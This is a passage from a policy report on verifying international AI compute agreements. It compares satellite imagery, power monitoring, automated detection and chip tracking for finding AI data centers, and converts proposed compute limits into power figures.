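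Electricity use is a second source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching both the grid and off-grid power plants. The Rubin cluster's 41–49 MW of facility power is about what 40,000 American homes use. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A foreign verifier would also normally need the utility's cooperation to see its records.

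If a site burns gas for its own power, the air pollution could also help locate it. But the satellite method that Gauld and colleagues used at Colossus 2 starts from a known power plant, so it would need changes to find an unknown one.

### Automated search

Software that can recognize data centers could search far more images than a person can. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" because it would need many labeled training images and because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial sites.

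At least one prototype exists, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason for the difference. A 10 MW site needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 m². A 1 MW site's chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12 m container.

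They also acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Four misses are too few to establish that the method fails below 10 MW. A classifier that could find half of such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, but nobody seems to have published a false-alarm figure for a wide-area search for AI data centers. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and five of them are undeclared AI data centers. A classifier that finds all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 200 for each real site. One analyst spending ten minutes on each image could check them all in about a month, but the list would be useless for choosing places to inspect in person. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still produce about 100 false alarms, which is a lot for a team of inspectors.

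Research on brick kilns gives an idea of how large automated searches can be. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on more than 1.3 million image tiles from five regions of South and Central Asia. The images have a resolution of about 15 cm, finer than most satellites provide. If each tile has the common width of 256 pixels, the whole set covers only about 1,900 km². Kilns are also easier to detect than data centers, because they share a few distinctive layouts, whereas data centers range from Amazon's plain sheds to a converted factory.

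Another approach sorts data centers by what companies have disclosed about them, without using images. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model on sites with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work. It treated all other sites as unknown rather than non-AI, since a site without public evidence may still have AI chips. The study uses the model to identify groups of sites where such evidence is more common than average, not to classify individual sites. This could help a verifier decide which known data centers to examine first, but it can't find a building that is missing from the records.

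### The largest sites keep growing

The running example holds compute constant, but the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, far too slowly to offset that growth. Dividing 3.3 by 1.4 gives growth in power of about 2.3 times a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate finding that the record for IT power doubles every ten months.

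A fixed amount of compute now needs less power, but the largest sites draw more. In September 2024, the first 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 set the record and drew 139 MW. Colossus 2 now has 11 times that compute and draws about 7 times the power. A new Rubin cluster with 100,000 H100e would need about a quarter of the 139 MW.

The largest sites should become even easier to find. The five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028 range from 1,531 to 2,263 MW, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. They also take long enough to build that satellites would have many chances to photograph the work, even in a cloudy region. At the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

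A fixed amount of compute, however, gets harder to spot from above with each generation of hardware, because it needs less power and so less outdoor equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten equate their 10 MW threshold with 10,000 H100e, which fits H100 servers if one ignores most of the overhead. But at the running example's ratios, 10 MW supports about 7,000 H100e with H100s, 12,000 with GB200s and 24,000–29,000 with Rubin racks.

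The Rubin version of the running example still draws three to four times the 10 MW threshold. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, 100,000 H100e will need only 10 MW in about four years. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a faster rate for chips, 1.6 times a year, which would shorten that to about three years.

Better algorithms may matter more than better chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with a 40% improvement in hardware, this would cut the power needed by a factor of about four each year. An agreement meant to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of ability would have to lower its compute limit every year, and the sites that had to be found would shrink even faster than in the running example.

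Scher and Thiergart also note that the same algorithms are more powerful with more compute, so whoever has the most compute will probably continue to have the most capable models. A verifier who cares only about the most advanced AI at any given time could therefore concentrate on the largest sites.

### Positions in the debate

Koopmanschap and Barten have collected several proposals for international agreements that would limit computing speed. The table converts these limits to H100e and then to IT power, assuming they refer to 8-bit operations. Anthony Aguirre and Andrea Miotti each propose prohibiting computing above one limit and requiring a license above a lower one. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

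| Proposed limit | Operations per second | H100e | IT power, GB200 | IT power, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^20 | 51,000 | 42 MW | 17–21 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10^19 | 5,100 | 4 MW | 2 MW |
| Aguirre, license | 10^18 | 510 | 0.4 MW | 0.2 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 10^17 | 51 | 42 kW | 17–21 kW |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 3 × 10^16 | 16 | 13 kW | 5–7 kW |

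Only the first limit corresponds to more than 10 MW on current hardware. Part of a single rack could exceed either of the two lowest limits, and no satellite could distinguish it from other office equipment.

Much of the disagreement about satellite images comes from people having different sizes of site in mind. When Epoch AI writes that massive chillers are hard to hide, it is describing the largest data centers, and even the skeptics largely agree about those. Scher and Thiergart call a data center with 100,000 H100s "likely detectable", and Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult, though not necessarily impossible, to conceal. But all of them were thinking of sites that draw roughly 100 MW or more, and the compute of 100,000 H100s now needs 34–41 MW.

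In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were skeptical of using images to track the spread of computing power. They were right that images don't show the type or number of chips. Their doubt about power consumption looks weaker now, since Epoch AI estimates the IT power of most known sites to within a factor of 1.4. The Federation of American Scientists answers them well on known sites, where the visible equipment supports a broad estimate, but its view on discovering new sites is close to theirs.

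Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should track chips rather than data centers, for three reasons:

- Developers may be able to train a model across many smaller sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, and they expect that a capable state could hide one.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, over 80% of the power used by data centers went to other kinds of computing, and some of the buildings are too sensitive for a government to open to inspectors.
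- Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the start.

How much the first reason matters depends on how well training works across distant sites. Google has already trained models across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart expect a determined government to accept the extra cost. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the same assumption as a precaution and concludes that an agreement would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. According to the paper, satellites can show the broad pattern of another country's investment in compute and power, but not what its computers are doing.

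The second reason is weaker for a site like the running example, because few ordinary data centers draw 40 MW. A rule for sites of that size would include far fewer unrelated buildings than the 5 MW rule that Scher and Thiergart criticize.

The third works well for chips not yet made but doesn't help with those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may have no traceable owner. If the count is in H100e, as Epoch AI's totals usually are, that would be enough for ten clusters the size of the running example. Some of these chips are probably spread among small companies that don't publish their purchases. But an agreement that began with chip tracking would still need a way to look for existing clusters.

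Scher and Thiergart favor monitoring both chips and data centers, with more reliance on chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. They consider none foolproof and recommend combining methods so that one can catch what another misses. This helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. Satellite images and energy monitoring both become less effective as a cluster's power falls, while customs data and whistleblowers depend much less on how much power it uses.

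Images can also help decide where to send inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to check what governments declare about their nuclear activities and to plan visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images and inspections for AI too, along with news reports, social media posts and records from companies that supply data centers. Supplier records could be especially useful for a reused building, because an order for a dozen large chillers is recorded before the chillers appear in any image.
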